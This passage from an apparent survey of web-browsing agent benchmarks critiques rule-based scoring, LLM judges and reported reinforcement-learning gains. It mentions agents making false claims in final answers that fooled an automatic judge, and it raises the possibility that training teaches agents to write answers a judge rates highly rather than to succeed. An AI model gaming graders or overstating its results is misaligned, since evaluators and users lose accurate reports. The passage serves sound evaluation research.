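| 15 steps, with written hints | 29.7% | 37.0% |
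| 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| 25 steps, with written hints | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The rules missed 9 to 14 successes in each setup. Some answers were correct but in the wrong format. In other cases, the agent had made the requested change but the final check did not detect it. One task asked for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. GPT 5.5 had the answer, about 3 hours 24 minutes, by the fourth step, but then issued several invalid commands while trying to finish. It eventually gave a correct exit command, which the system still recorded as an error.

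The reviewers looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. A separate comparison covers mistakes in both directions. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agent attempts with human labels. About a fifth of the WebArena attempts that the rules passed were failures according to people. Missed successes were more common, however, and they were very unevenly distributed:

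| Model | WebArena success according to the rules | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (open) | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (open) | 18.4% | 22.4% |

Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL had about the same success rate under rule-based scoring, but Claude 3.7's was 22 points higher when people judged the results. The percentages suggest fewer than 80 attempts per model, so the exact gap is uncertain, but rule-based scores from this period may have considerably understated the proprietary models' performance.

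The same problem could exaggerate the benefit of reinforcement learning. An agent trained with these rules as its reward gets thousands of chances to learn which answer formats pass, while an untrained model has to guess. Some of WebAgent-R1's gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better browsing. The size of this effect is unclear because the human reviews covered only untrained models. For scale, the rules failed 12 of the 63 tasks that GPT 5.5 completed in its best setup, more than WebAgent-R1's nine-task lead over o3.

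WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark, addresses several of these faults. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), its makers audited the tasks and reference answers, put the data under version control, and introduced deterministic checks. Unlike grading by GPT-4, these checks always give the same verdict on the same attempt. They examine the agent's recorded interactions with the site as well as its final answer, so they should catch some completed changes that a check of the final page would miss.

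*Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks in the repaired version, because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need was no longer available to download.

Other teams score WebArena in their own ways. The evaluation of *Surfer 2* (2025), a company's general-purpose computer agent, can combine checks of the final URL and page with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The agent also received a short extra prompt for each category of task. A leaderboard may list all of these results as "WebArena", but a difference of one or two percentage points between them means very little.

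### A trained model inside a larger system

*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is important to check which model produced a score. The paper is largely about online reinforcement learning, and it reports 71.6% on WebArena, the highest score on the leaderboard in January 2026. But the agent that achieved this score has four parts, and none of them is the model the team trained with reinforcement learning on WebArena.

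A planner breaks the task into steps, a grounder turns each step into a click or a typed command, a reflector checks what happened, and a summariser writes the final answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro does the planning, checking and summarising. The grounder is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that the team trained by supervised fine-tuning. People also wrote tips for each WebArena site. The 71.6% success rate therefore mostly measures how well Gemini 3 Pro performs in a well-designed harness.

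Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, working alone, reached a 38.1% success rate on WebArena after the team trained it through reinforcement learning with GRPO and two kinds of reward. WebJudge scores the whole attempt on task completion, whether the actions hit the intended elements, and efficiency. The system discards attempts that ended at a login wall or in a network failure.

A set of rules then checks each step. An action gets a small penalty, such as 0.001, if it fails to run or if it misses every working element and leaves the screen unchanged. An action that opens a new page or hits a working button gets no penalty, even if it was the wrong button. If none of these rules applies, a vision model decides whether the step made progress. The step rewards therefore discourage wasted clicks but do little to show the agent which clicks are useful.

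Two details make the 38.1% look better than an ordinary success rate would. It is a pass@5 score, so a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The model had also trained on the same task instructions that made up the test set, though it had no access to the reference answers and the reward didn't use them.

Guo and colleagues compare their pass@5 score of 38.1% with 26.1% for TTI, which they say also trained on test instructions. If TTI's score comes from single attempts, as is usual, much of the 12-point lead could come from the four extra attempts. The untrained Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking is a fairer comparison because it was also scored on pass@5. It got 27.4%, so training added 10.7 points on pass@5, and it added 8.1 points on single attempts.

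Much of that improvement came from the map, where the success rate rose from 8.2% to 42.3%. The other four sites gained between 3.5 and 9.3 points. The pattern was the opposite on WebArena-Lite, where the map hardly improved. Before training, the model scored around 30% on each of the other sites, so it may have had a specific difficulty with the map that training removed.

### Results on live websites

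OpenWebRL provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning improves agents on real websites. Yang and colleagues tested their 4B agent on three live benchmarks before training, after imitation learning and after reinforcement learning. They compared it with proprietary systems, using scores taken from the Fara-7B and MolmoWeb papers.

| Agent | Step limit | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
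|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 30 | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 30 | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5, accessibility tree | 30 | 70.6% | 41.9% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5, labelled screenshots | 100 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% | 65.8% |
| o3, labelled screenshots | 100 | 79.3% | 55.4% | 49.7% | 61.5% |
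| Gemini 3 Flash, accessibility tree | 30 | 74.4% | 34.8% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, accessibility tree | 100 | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 100 | 70.9% | 58.3% | 24.7% | 51.3% |
| Google's computer-use model | 100 | 88.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 69.3% |

Reinforcement learning added 16.4 points to the average, more than the 12.7 points from imitation. The standard error of that gain is about 2.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same team ran all three versions with the same harness and judges, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than those with proprietary systems. The 8B agent improved similarly, from 48.0% to 56.7% after imitation and 68.7% after reinforcement learning.

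The 4B agent leads GPT-5 by 17 points when both are limited to 30 steps. When GPT-5 gets labelled screenshots and 100 steps, the lead shrinks to 2.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.5 points from the higher step limit alone. The 4B agent had a lower step limit than most of the agents it was compared with, which was a disadvantage.

Separate tests of the same models add to the uncertainty. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports Online-Mind2Web scores of 42.3% for GPT-5 and 39.0% for o3, both in a harness called SeeAct. With labelled screenshots, the corresponding scores are 57.7% and 55.4%. The harness also affects the cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct for $246 and 40.0% in a harness called Browser-Use for $1,577.

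GPT-5 and o3 also date from 2025. Reported success rates for newer proprietary systems exceed 90% on Online-Mind2Web, though with different judges. OpenWebRL therefore shows that a 4B model can roughly match proprietary agents released about a year earlier.

The agent's official scores also depend on a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and reduces blocking. Yang and colleagues measured progress during training without this service, always taking the model's most probable output and using GPT-4.1 as the judge. In those tests, the agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose to somewhere above 50%, even with blocked tasks excluded. The finished agent's official score is 67.0%. Some of the difference comes from further training, but someone running the same weights on an ordinary browser should still expect fewer successes.

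### The illusion of progress

By early 2025, several companies had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that these scores reflected the benchmark more than the agents' ability. To test this, they built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It never used the website's own search or filters. On a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, it succeeded 51% of the time.

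On a sample from Online-Mind2Web, the same agent succeeded 22% of the time. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. The researchers then tested six well-known agents on the full benchmark, with people scoring every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of those four was SeeAct, a simple agent released in early 2024, so most of the newer agents did no better despite more than a year of apparent progress.

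Besides having easy tasks, WebVoyager uses an automatic judge that reads the agent's final answer, and false claims in that answer often led it to pass failed attempts. When the judge ran on GPT-4o, its verdicts matched people's 73.9% of the time, compared with the 85.3% that the WebVoyager paper reported for an earlier judge and agent. Agreement fell further on long attempts, where the judge had to process too many screenshots at once.

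These criticisms are from 2025, and the newest agents do well on Online-Mind2Web too. The criticisms still matter because most papers on small open agents continue to report WebVoyager scores, and 74% on WebVoyager is much less impressive than 67% on Online-Mind2Web.

### Judges and changing websites

Changing the model a judge runs on can shift an agent's score by more than most of the gaps between agents. Human graders scored Operator's attempts on Online-Mind2Web at 61.3%. WebJudge scored the same attempts at 71.8% when it ran on GPT-4o and 58.3% when it ran on o4-mini.

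OpenWebRL's score on this benchmark comes from a different judge, the AgentTrek protocol running on o4-mini. When Xue and colleagues tested AgentTrek with GPT-4o on three agents, it agreed with people only 66.9% of the time, while WebJudge averaged about 85% on the same agents. The newer o4-mini may well do better, since it improved the other judges they tested. But the agent's true success rate could plausibly be several points away from 67.0%, and having people check a few hundred attempts would be more useful than running another benchmark.

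A lenient judge matters less when comparing stages of training, because the same judge scores every stage. It could still favour the final agent if reinforcement learning taught that agent to write more convincing answers. Using different models to judge answers in training and testing makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

The websites also change between tests. A shop may discontinue a product, or an airline may redesign its search form. Many WebVoyager tasks contained dates that had passed, so Yang and colleagues used a version that the Fara-7B team had cleaned up, which has 595 tasks instead of 643. The makers of Online-Mind2Web replace broken tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but two papers published a year apart may have tested somewhat different tasks on noticeably different sites. This is a particular risk for copied scores, such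 as those of the proprietary models in OpenWebRL's comparison.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar websites?

WebArena-Lite can't be used to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar websites, because they train and test on the same sites. The live benchmarks provide only indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, but they don't mention trying to keep the websites separate. Their demonstrations covered 70 websites, many of them popular. Online-Mind2Web also uses popular websites, so some of its sites probably appeared in training.

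The gains suggest that familiarity with particular websites isn't the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning added 13.9 points on WebVoyager, which has only 15 websites, and 20.0 points on Online-Mind2Web, which has 136. If the agent had mainly memorised particular sites, the larger gain should have been on WebVoyager. The comparison is only suggestive, because WebVoyager's scores started higher and had less room to rise.

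Guo and colleagues collected tasks on 87 live websites that were absent from training and used WebJudge to score each attempt out of 5. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 2.01. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised this to 3.09, and a version that also learned from recordings of good attempts reached 3.56.

This is encouraging, but the result is an average rating, not a success rate, so it is hard to say how many more tasks the agent completed. The averages also leave out attempts that a login wall or network failure stopped, and the number of these ranged from 10 to 17 across versions. More importantly, WebJudge also supplied the rewards during training, so part of the improvement could come from the agent learning to produce what WebJudge rates highly.

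WebGym provides stronger evidence, because its agent gained nearly 17 points on websites held out of training. PAE's smaller agent gained 7 points on 85 websites it had not seen during reinforcement learning. Both agents were trained on tasks from many live websites.

Training on a narrower range of tasks seems to transfer less well. In the WorkArena experiments by Vattikonda and colleagues, reinforcement learning added 7 points on new versions of the training tasks but only 2.4 points on tasks absent from training, although all the tasks ran on the same business software. An agent that has learned to fill in one form may therefore still need training on another form in the same software.
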